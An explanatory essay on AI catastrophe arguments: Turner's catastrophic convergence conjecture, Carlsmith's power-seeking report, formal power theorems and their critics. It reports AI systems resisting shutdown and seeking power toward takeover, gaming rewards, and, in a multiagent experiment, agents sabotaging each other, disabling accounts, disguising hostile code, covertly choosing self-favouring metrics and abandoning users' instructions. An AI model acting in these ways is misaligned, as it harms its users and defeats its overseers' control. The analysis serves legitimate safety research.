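# Catastrophe from many AI agents that individually seek no power

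## The question and the ideas it rests on

Much of the worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) centers on one scenario, in which developers build an AI system whose goal differs from what they wanted. The system plans well enough to work out that money, computers and influence over people would help it reach that goal, so it acquires them, and eventually people can no longer stop it. In 2020 the AI researcher Alexander Turner proposed a general version of this idea, the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds roughly that misaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an AI reason to seek power.

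In another storyline, no AI system seeks power. Companies and households put very large numbers of AI agents to work on small jobs. No agent pursues anything beyond its job, but together they do enormous damage because they all make the same mistake, set off one another's failures, or use up something everybody needs. Could that amount to a catastrophe, and if so, what would that imply for Turner's conjecture? The answer depends partly on how AI systems behave and partly on what "misaligned", "power" and "catastrophe" mean.

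### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting on its surroundings, with little human direction. Many current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, and the model's output triggers actions such as a database search, a payment or an email. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that opens a complaint, finds the customer's account, writes a reply, checks it against company policy and sends it. The model picks each step as it goes, so the same agent may take different steps on the same task another day.

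Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, sort agents along four dimensions: autonomy (how much an agent does without a person directing it), efficacy (how much it can change in its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can take on). The agents in the second storyline have a lot of autonomy and narrow jobs, but the models they run on may be far more general. An agent that buys water for a factory may run on a model that could also write poetry or plan a holiday, and thousands of agents with unrelated jobs can share that model and its blind spots.

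According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), language models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots, so developers have to examine an agent's instructions, tools and surroundings as well as its model.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets a modest standard for saying that a program has goals. A system counts as planning if we can predict its behavior by treating it as something that uses a model of the world to choose actions with highly rated results. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets this standard, but a thermostat does not. Whether a system meets it does not show whether the system is conscious or has feelings.

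### Misalignment

An agent is misaligned if it has or acts on goals that the people affected would not want it to pursue. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this comes about. In goal misspecification, the goal that people give a system only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. In goal misgeneralisation, a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

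Bengio and colleagues allow that an agent may be meant to follow the wishes of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. These groups can disagree, so an agent may do exactly what its owner wants at everyone else's expense.

Carlsmith also distinguishes bad goals from honest mistakes. Suppose a designer builds a system to make money on the stock market, and it buys a share that then falls. The system was wrong about the share but was still pursuing the designer's goal, so Carlsmith classes its behaviour as unintended but not misaligned. He admits that he has no rigorous way to tell faulty goals from other faults, and the coin experiment suggests why one is hard to find. An observer could say either that the agent had the wrong goal (reach that spot) or that it had the right goal but a false belief about where coins are.

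### Why power helps with almost any goal

In this literature, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner later formalized this idea mathematically. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that power, resources and survival are useful for most final goals, and that many agents with different goals will therefore pursue them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once somebody turns it off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent it. Extra computers would improve its game, so it also has a reason to take them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whose they are. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives"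 and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making just 32 paperclips, could go on gathering resources to check and recheck its count, if doing so had no relevant downside for it. But Bostrom says that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to expand, and that nobody yet fully understands how the presence of other powerful agents changes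 these incentives. By his account, then, the thesis may need qualifying for a crowd of roughly equal agents.

Carlsmith cites experimental support for instrumental convergence from a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran between teams of simulated agents. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the environment, because the team that controlled them tended to win. Carlsmith warns that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about advanced systems, which could be false if, for example, ordinary training produced systems that never considered plans for gaining power.

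### The argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith wrote his report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and it contains the best-known attempt to turn these ideas into an argument with numbered premises. It concerns existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and it concerns AI systems with a particular combination of abilities. They outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. In plain words, the argument says that by 2070:

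1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, because of faults in their goals, and will together do very great damage (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth).
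5. This power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so the probability that all six are true is the product of six conditional probabilities. In April 2021 Carlsmith put it at about 5%. He gave the first premise about 65%, which implies a probability of roughly 8% for the other five together, given the first. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He describes the original figure as subjective and highly unstable. Other people have found the argument's structure more useful than the number.

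Premises 4 and 5 concern the combined effects of all the AI systems that go wrong, so the argument does not require one dominant AI. It is single-agent in the sense that individual systems seek power, each gaining or keeping it to pursue its own faulty goal.

Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct other kinds of misalignment before they threatened humanity's whole future. He imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its goals makes it send electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly from this misaligned behaviour, but the AI does not break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist the engineers who come to take it off the grid. Its existing power limits the harm it can do, and it will not fight to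 keep that power when people try to stop it. Carlsmith compares this to a leaking nuclear plant, where the contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

He presents power-seeking as the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, but acknowledges other concerns about AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence and scenarios in which people lose control of AI, reports that power-seeking has been discussed extensively.

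### Three imagined cases

Carlsmith worries less about AI that seeks no power because he thinks people can contain it. In his grid example, only one system is faulty, and the engineers know which one. The following cases have many more faulty systems.

In Case A, a million office assistants run on the same model. One morning a badly worded security notice goes out, and every assistant takes it to mean that the software it manages is dangerous. As a result, a million offices lose their systems that day.

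In Case B, a fault at one cloud firm (a company that rents out computing) leads AI agents to move their clients' work to rival firms. The rivals' own agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock newcomers out. Businesses then switch to their own machines, agents at power utilities cut supply to protect the grid from the extra load, and agents at banks freeze payments they can no longer confirm. Each reaction is sensible given the one before it, but together they stop services.

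In Case C, thousands of purchasing agents buy water for farms and factories that draw on one underground supply. Each agent takes a little more than its client's share of what the rain replaces, and the supply runs down.

Case B borrows most of its plot from *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay that opens with a fictional cascade in July 2028, in which hundreds of people die and stock markets lose trillions of dollars before engineers restore some order. The cascade has only the evidential weight of a story, but it shows what a failure with no culprit might look like. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the term "emergent" for system behaviour that nobody can deduce from the individual components, because it arises from their interaction. Case B fits this definition, but Case A does not, because the assistants need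 not interact and a tester could have found the fault by showing the notice to one of them. In Case C, anyone who knows how many agents are buying and how fast the water returns can calculate the harm by simple addition.

No agent in these cases seeks control of anything beyond its task. None of them does any of the things that Carlsmith says power-seeking might involve, such as hacking, making backup copies of itself, misleading people about its goals or resisting shutdown.

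The water case is the least clear, because acquiring resources is on Bostrom's list of convergent goals and water is a resource. The purchasing agents use up the water in their clients' work and end the day no better able to do anything else, which looks different from acquiring means for whatever may come next. Still, a defender of Turner's conjecture could argue that buying water counts as seeking power, and answering that objection requires a stricter definition of seeking power.

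### Catastrophe and refutation

One question is whether any of these cases could be a catastrophe. Turner uses the word for an event that destroys humanity's ability to get what it wants, which requires far more than great loss of life or money. The fictional cascade of July 2028 does not qualify, since the survivors get their markets and electricity back. To qualify, a case would have to be much larger, be much harder to recover from, or hit a society that could no longer manage without its agents. Bengio and colleagues call something close to that last condition "passive loss of control", in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they lose control even if no AI takes it.

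The other question is whether such a catastrophe would refute the claim that misaligned AI brings catastrophe through an agent's power. It might not, even if we assume the worst outcome. If the million assistants in Case A only misread a notice, they made an honest mistake in Carlsmith's sense, and a claim about misaligned goals does not cover them. The purchasing agents in Case C serve their clients faithfully, so whether they are misaligned depends on whether we judge them by the wishes of their clients or of everyone who drinks the water. The answer also depends on how strong the claim is. A single counterexample refutes the claim that every such catastrophe comes from an AI's power-seeking, but a claim about what misaligned goals tend to lead to can hold despite many.

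## The conjecture that catastrophe comes from power-seeking

Turner stated his conjecture as a tendency in a February 2020 blog post, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power ..." A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation, and it is optimal for a goal if no other policy would achieve the goal better. Turner calls a goal aligned if its optimal policies all do what we want, counting only policies that stay optimal as the agent cares more about the future. He judges this by how the agent's behaviour affects people, whatever the agent is trying to do.

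The conjecture describes what would happen if an agent pursued its goal perfectly and with a long view. Nobody has built such an agent. The office assistants in Case A fall well short of it, since they misread a security notice, which an assistant with an optimal policy would be unlikely to do.

### Attainable utility and two kinds of catastrophe

Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation. Turner illustrates it with a land grab. One person builds a settlement, and another takes it over, fortifies it and hires guards. The new owner can farm the land, trade its goods or give it back, so he has high attainable utility for many goals, while the builder can do almost nothing there. The river beside the settlement is polluted, so both have low attainable utility for getting clean water, and nobody has gained the access they lost.

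Turner's definition of catastrophe applies to any agent, not only to humanity. He calls a catastrophe objective if it leaves many agents with different goals unable to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would. A value-specific catastrophe is catastrophic only for an agent with unusual goals. For example, a single tied shoe would be a catastrophe for an agent that values only worlds where nobody has ever tied a shoe.

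Turner thinks that most catastrophes for humans are objective. Human values may be complicated and easy to get wrong, but our ability to pursue them is less fragile. With energy, time, resources and competence we can build a better future, and a disaster in one place does not stop us from improving things elsewhere. He tests this on an imagined psychological trauma that leaves people unable to get what they want but does not affect trout or AI systems. The traumatised people have lost power in general, even though the harm looks value-specific, because they would also be worse at surviving, or at building red cubes if they wanted to.

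One reader of the post objected that "catastrophe" in this sense seems to mean that humans lose control, which would happen even if a benevolent AI took over. Turner replied that a powerful agent that helps people get what they want does not destroy their ability to get it. Another reader pointed to extreme suffering. For many people, an event like the Holocaust may weigh so heavily that no later good could make up for it. On that view, an event could be as bad as anything we can imagine but fall outside Turner's definition because it left the survivors with most of their power.

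### The two sub-claims

Turner derives the conjecture from two sub-claims. One is that as long as humans control the future, their long-term attainable utility remains reasonably high, so no catastrophe has happened. The other is that the only realistic reason for agents to take control from us is to gain power for their own goals.

Turner supports the claim about motives with an argument about competition. He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Their reward functions are identical, but they are rivals, like two people who each want all the coffee. Most of the things Ogre might do require resources that Giant wants to keep for itself, and they can't both be in charge. Most agents don't want power for its own sake, but Turner thinks the same competition usually arises, because most goals require resources and include no concern for anyone else.

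The two sub-claims are that a catastrophe means humans have lost control, and that if an agent took that control, it did so to gain power. Together they imply a power-seeking AI only if some agent took the control that humans lost. But people can lose control of something without anyone gaining it, as with the polluted river. Turner avoids this problem by considering a single smart AI acting on the world. He explicitly sets aside structural risk, meaning here the broader consequences of many parties deploying similar agents, and calls it important but out of scope.

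### A formula for power

The conjecture is informal, but Turner had already begun to give "power" an exact meaning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states together with the actions that lead from one state to another, where what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A reward function gives every state a number and stands for a goal. They define power as

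POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where:

- s is the agent's present state;
- R(s) is the reward for being in that state, under the reward function R;
- γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now;
- V\*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted reward that the agent could collect starting from s, which is its attainable utility for the goal R;
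- E is the average over many reward functions, drawn from some chosen distribution.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns a total into something like an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose a robot in a workshop can stay there, enter a storeroom whose door locks behind it, or switch itself off. From the storeroom it can only stay or switch off, and once off it remains off. Each of these three states has a random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. One draw might give 0.2 for the workshop, 0.9 for the storeroom and 0.4 for being off. With γ = 0.9, the robot's best plan from the workshop is to enter the storeroom and stay, for a total of 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.81 × 0.9) + ... = 8.3. Subtracting the workshop's reward of 0.2 leaves 8.1,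 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9. For a robot already off, the total is 4, and the same steps give 0.4.

In both calculations the result is the best reward that the robot can still reach. POWER is therefore the average size of the largest of three, two or one random numbers:

| State | States where the robot can still settle | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | workshop, storeroom, off | 3/4 |
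| Storeroom | storeroom, off | 2/3 |
| Off | off | 1/2 |

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Staying in the workshop thus seeks more power than entering the storeroom, which seeks more than switching off. The definition compares where the actions lead, regardless of why the robot chooses them.

Being off has the highest reward in a third of draws, so the robot keeps running for two thirds of these random goals. But staying in the workshop, the most power-seeking option, is optimal for only a third of them. An optimal agent is therefore not power-seeking by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also by Turner, describes an environment in which gaining power is a detour. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but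 the second is optimal for two thirds of random goals.

The numbers also depend on the distribution of goals. If we draw only goals that reward being off, being off has the highest POWER. Turner and his co-authors deal with this by rearranging rewards. If we assign 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 to the robot's three states in all six possible orders, being off gets the top reward in two of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. They prove a more general result, which is roughly that if the futures one action opens up contain a copy of those another opens up, then for any starting goal, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. In this sense, they conclude that "most" reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in environments where shutdown is a single state with no exit.

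None of this yet concerns harm to others. The paper ends with a conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of whether, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others. The catastrophic convergence conjecture needs this step from seeking power to disempowering others.

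### What Turner excepts

Turner claims that when a catastrophic policy is optimal for some goal, it tends to be optimal because of the power it brings. He does not claim that every misaligned goal leads to catastrophe. An AI whose only optimal policy is to do nothing is misaligned but, he says, harmless. He also admits that catastrophes can happen without power-seeking. An "evil" AI that values hurting people for its own sake would cause one directly, and an AI could mismanage a power grid and trigger a nuclear war.

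A commenter questioned whether even an AI that does nothing is harmless. If someone replaced an asteroid-defence system's goal with the goal of doing nothing, or if the system shut down at the critical moment, its inaction could be catastrophic. This is a good objection, because whether an idle system does harm depends on how much people have come to rely on it, which we can't tell from its goal alone.

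### Three readings

It helps to separate three claims that a reader might take from the post.

On the tendency reading, which is closest to Turner's text, the conjecture is about what usually makes a single agent's optimal policy catastrophic. Refuting it would take a broad class of ordinary misaligned goals whose optimal policies ruin humanity for some reason other than the power they bring the agent. One disaster would not be enough, and a disaster caused by clumsy agents would not bear on the conjecture directly, since clumsy agents do not follow optimal policies.

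On the strict reading, every catastrophe from misaligned but not malevolent AI is due to an AI's power-seeking. One catastrophe, in Turner's sense, that misaligned AI caused without any AI involved seeking power would refute this. The nuclear war that starts with a badly run power grid would qualify if the AI running the grid was misaligned. Turner mentions that possibility himself, so he can't have meant the strict reading.

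According to the outcome reading, every such catastrophe is a loss of human power, whoever or whatever takes it away. An emptied aquifer or a collapsed payment system could fit this reading as well as a robot coup. A counterexample would be a catastrophe that left people as able as before to achieve a wide range of goals, but Turner's definition of catastrophe leaves little room for one. The best candidate is the commenter's case of suffering so terrible that nothing later could make up for it, but counting that as a catastrophe requires a different definition.

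One reader of *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* expected people to confuse these claims. The reader gave the example that people teleported to the Moon tend to die from lack of oxygen. This is true, but oxygen alone would not necessarily save them, because other conditions on the Moon could also kill them. The reader worried about an accidental "motte-and-bailey", in which someone defends a modest claim and then draws conclusions that require a bolder one. The reader suggested stating the bolder claim openly: for goals that are not evil, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.

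The difference between the two readings matters in practice because Turner went on to propose avoiding catastrophe by having AI systems achieve their goals without gaining power. If power-seeking is the only route to catastrophe, this would protect us from everything the conjecture covers. But under the tendency reading, power-seeking is only the usual route, and only for one agent at a time, so the proposal could leave other routes open.

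### Turner's later doubts

In the last post of the series, Turner gave 70% credence to the conjecture and 75% to the claim that agents trained by powerful methods on arbitrary reward signals would generally try to take over the world. He added that his theorems applied only to optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe, which is unrealistic, but he still found them informative.

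Turner later became less confident in that use of the theorems. He had already corrected an early version of the result, which claimed without further conditions that optimal policies tend to seek power, after Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out a mistake in his interpretation. A critic then told him online that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would resemble a cheat sheet more than a skill. Turner defended his simplified model at the time, but later wrote that the critic had been very right and that ignoring the point had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for goals that an AI represents internally and plans with.

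Turner also changed his mind about reward. The 2020 post treats a reward function as a specification of what an agent wants, which he calls a misconception in a note added later. During training, reward controls how strongly each example changes the program's internal settings, and the finished program need not want reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that early texts on AI risk, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, rest on a similar misunderstanding of reinforcement learning and misdirected research. If he is right, the fact that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions isn't enough to show that most trained systems will seek power. We would also need to know which goals training tends to produce.

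### Would agents seek power to a catastrophic degree?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the same weak point. He splits the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Neither covers how far agents would go. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for fearing power-seeking AI needs this stronger claim, and Thorstad finds that the usual arguments do not establish it. As an example, he says that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

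The informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, and that these agents would pursue their goals even if doing so disempowered people. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. To be dangerous enough, an agent would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that achieving it outweighed the harm. He thinks the known failures are far less severe. In one, an agent that lost points for visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began hoarding the keys.

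Thorstad also thinks that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes on a grand scale. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is thin evidence, because it shows what a model wrote about a hypothetical case, and the worry is about what agents do with real tools.

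He has better arguments against the theorems. The first is that they support the wrong premise. They suggest that agents will avoid shutdown, which would help explain why people could not stop an AI that wanted to take over, but not why it would want to. Power in the formal sense is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

He then imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures contain a copy of everything outside, so by the counting argument most goals favour going in. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then telling a dangerous AI about Dreamland would be an easy fix. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would see one sheep-counting state as much like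 another. That is plausible, but it gives up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection is to the rearranged rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but he denies that he could easily have ended up with it, since his upbringing did not assign values at random. AI training does not assign them at random either. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of his critique, adds what he calls the wise fool problem, which is that the agent in these arguments is supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity but is modelled as too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so.

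Defenders answer that the conjecture is about misaligned goals, and that an agent's goal includes everything it cares about. On this view, Thorstad's respect for the law is part of his goal, so his choice not to rob a bank is not a counterexample. He could grant this and still ask why a trained system's goals should differ from the intended ones by enough to matter.

A defender can also argue from the goals people actually write instead of counting states, as Turner did when discussing his theorems. These goals are usually simple, and their rewards add up over time, so an agent does better if it keeps running and secures the means to earn more. This answers the Dreamland objection, because a delivery robot makes no deliveries in Dreamland. But the argument assumes that training gives the agent the goal its reward function describes, which Turner later came to doubt.

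The most careful defence comes from another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, whose *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) answers Thorstad's 2024 version. Tarsney models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and picks whatever gives the best expected result. The agent's goals are random, and the model does not assume, as Turner's theorems do, that reward adds up step by step. He finds that power is a convergent goal in this setting, so the old idea contains some truth. But he also proves that any notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal fails to rank some of an agent's options against each other. In many situations, we therefore cannot predict what the agent will do without knowing more about its goals.

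Tarsney requires less of the larger argument than Thorstad does. If agents tend to seek power by default, and alignment is hard, developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. That uncertainty could be enough to make deployment dangerous, even if nobody can show that the agent will seek power. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the argument deserves, because alignment may not be so hard.

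Thorstad seems right that the theorems do not show that trained agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He has not shown that they wouldn't, and does not claim to have. His critique weakens the conjecture's forecast of catastrophe from misaligned goals. It does not weaken the claim that if such a catastrophe happens, power-seeking will be the cause, and it gives no reason to think that disasters without power-seeking are less likely. Tarsney's defence does not cover those disasters either. He expects power to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and an agent that buys water for a factory has no such chance.

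## What it means for an agent to seek no power

A catastrophe without power-seeking is possible only if some agents can do useful work and seek no power. Hardly any agents qualify under the formal definitions. Turner and colleagues compare actions by what they lead to, regardless of the agent's reasons. Thorstad quotes a passage in which they class avoiding shutdown as power-seeking, because an agent that keeps running has more options than one that is shut down. By that standard, a program that copies files overnight counts as power-seeking because it keeps running until morning.

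Tarsney's simplest definition is just as broad. Choice A gives an agent at least as much power as choice B if the agent could bring about after A every result it could bring about after B, with whatever chance of success. An office assistant that accepts calendar access therefore gains power, because it can do everything it could do before and can also book meetings.

These definitions work well for proving general results about what helps with many goals. But if every useful step counts as seeking power, any catastrophe involving working AI agents also involves power-seeking, and the strict reading of Turner's conjecture becomes almost impossible to refute. A fair test of the conjecture needs a definition under which an agent can do its job without seeking power.

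### Having power and seeking it

An agent can have power without seeking it. If a city puts an agent in charge of its water valves, the agent can cut off water to any street, even if it never does anything to gain more control.

An agent can also gain power as a side effect. Suppose it writes a small program to sort one firm's invoices. It can then sort anybody's invoices, though it wrote the program only for that job. If the agent had written the program in order to be able to do more later, it would have been seeking power as a means. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of power-seeking, and Omohundro's chess robot, which takes extra computers to improve its game, is an example. An agent that seeks power as an end would want power even with nothing to use it for, like Turner's imagined rivals Ogre and Giant.

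The same action can fit any of these descriptions except the first, because they differ only in the agent's reasons. One way to tell which applies is to offer the agent two equally quick and reliable ways to finish its task, one of which also gives it a new password. If it gains power only as a side effect, it has no preference between them. If it keeps choosing the password, it is probably seeking power. Many language-model agents also write out some reasoning before they act, which is useful evidence but may not include everything that produces the action.

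People can lose power even when an agent seeks none for itself. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) describes simulated assistants trained to increase a user's influence or choice without being told what the user wanted. In a sample run, all four training objectives tested increased the user's influence or choice but reduced a bystander's. The bystander's loss was a side effect of rewarding the assistants for giving power to the user.

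### Power over people and access for a task

Every agent needs some access and resources. A customer-service agent needs the customer's record, and a purchasing agent needs a budget. Access and resources are useful for many goals, but the worry about misaligned AI is mainly that it could gain control over people, including the ability to decide what they can do and whether they can stop it.

How much an agent takes, and what it does when people want it back, usually shows whether it is seeking power or only access for its task. An agent that looks up one customer's address because it needs it is getting access for its task. If it copies the whole customer database in case the rest is useful later, it is seeking power as a means. The same is true if it changes the password so that nobody can interrupt the search, even if all it ultimately wants is the address.

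The amount of resources an agent uses is, on its own, weak evidence of whether it seeks power. A medical research agent might need an entire data centre for a month and use it without seeking control over anyone, but locking one colleague out of one file is a small exercise of power over a person.

Purchases of scarce resources are harder to classify because they leave less for everyone else. Each time the purchasing agents in Case C buy water, they reduce what other people can do. But they don't buy it for that reason, and they would buy the same amount if the supply were endless. An agent that bought up water rights to keep rivals from getting them would have no reason to do so if there were plenty for everyone.

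### What problematic power-seeking requires

In a later series of essays, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. We have to ask whether seeking power is an AI's best option, given everything it cares about and everything else it could do, and not just whether it has some reason to seek power.

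He calls an AI "rogue" if it seeks power in problematic and unintended ways, and he lists the conditions for the standard version of this. The first four conditions in the table concern agency, the next two motivation, and the last incentives. The right-hand column applies them to an agent that buys one day's water for a factory.

| Condition | What it requires | The water-buying agent |
|---|---|---|
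| Planning | It can look for plans, choose between them and carry them out | Yes |
| Planning-driven behaviour | Planning produces what it does in this case | Usually |
| Coherence | It sticks to a plan for long enough to complete it | For a day's work |
| Considering rogue options | Its search includes plans for gaining power, so it must understand how to get power and what it could do with it | Possibly |
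| Concern for outcomes | It cares at least partly about causing some result in the world | Yes, a full tank |
| Time horizon | It has time to gain the power and then use it for that result | Not for large amounts of power |
| Incentives | Going rogue looks better overall than its best alternative | Rarely |

Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation. An inability to plan is therefore unlikely to be what makes a narrow agent safe, and the model behind it may understand well how people gain power. The clearest limit on such an agent is time. In Carlsmith's example, an agent must finish a coding task within ten minutes. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help in principle, but the agent might not have time. He expects many useful tasks to be short enough that even a highly competent agent would have little reason to acquire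 power or resources on a large scale.

To benefit from seeking power, an agent needs a horizon long enough to gain power and use it. Ten minutes probably isn't enough to take over a company, but an agent can change a password in seconds. A short horizon therefore makes large-scale power-seeking unlikely but still allows it on a small scale.

Carlsmith explains incentives with the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to leave the country and live under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money if she has to live that way, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is with her current life.

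For the water-buying agent, buying water is a very good alternative to going rogue. Suppose that buying water fills the tank 99% of the time, that a successful takeover of the water company would fill it for certain, and that a failed takeover would leave it empty. Even an agent with no scruples that cared only about the tank would buy the water unless the takeover had more than a 99% chance of success. Carlsmith notes that the classic argument for AI takeover tends to assume an AI so powerful that it could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Fear of failure and scruples would hardly matter to such an AI, and even a slight benefit could be enough to motivate a takeover. One purchasing agent among thousands has far less power than that.

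This reasoning is weaker for jobs that require a longer view, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. Training could also produce concerns that reach further than the designers intended. For example, an agent that learned to avoid harm might also try to avoid harm in the distant future. Even so, Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that don't meet all of the conditions on agency and motivation. If he is right, a large population of useful agents that seek no power is at least plausible.

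### Three agents and one server

An agent that has no reason to seek power when it works alone may gain one when another agent gets in its way. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) deliberately created this situation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave three copies of the same model a computer each and told them to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. The backend was written in Python and ran on a fourth machine, and each copy had to move it to a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model they tested.

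All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised hostile code as harmless.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some in passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, when all the agents agreed on a way to stop, and the rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the experiments, ranks Sonnet 5 second for truces. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

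The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, and Anthropic counted the eventual agreement as a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner.

Some truces also went against the users' interests. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself in its reasoning not to be seen picking metrics to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post on the experiments, objects that the agents' agreement denied two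 of the three users what they had asked for.

The post also says these numbers should not be used to estimate how often agents fight in real deployments, because the researchers deliberately assigned the contradictory tasks, gave the agents full administrative rights, and tested only Claude models. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment but gives no details of that case.

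### Is locking out a rival power-seeking?

There is a reasonable case that the agents did not seek power. They wanted to finish one migration, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they wanted control of the server for any other project. One copy of Mythos Preview seems to have been trying to get the job done when it considered revoking the others' access. It wrote that doing so would be very aggressive and "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but that the alternative might be an endless conflict that made the system unusable.

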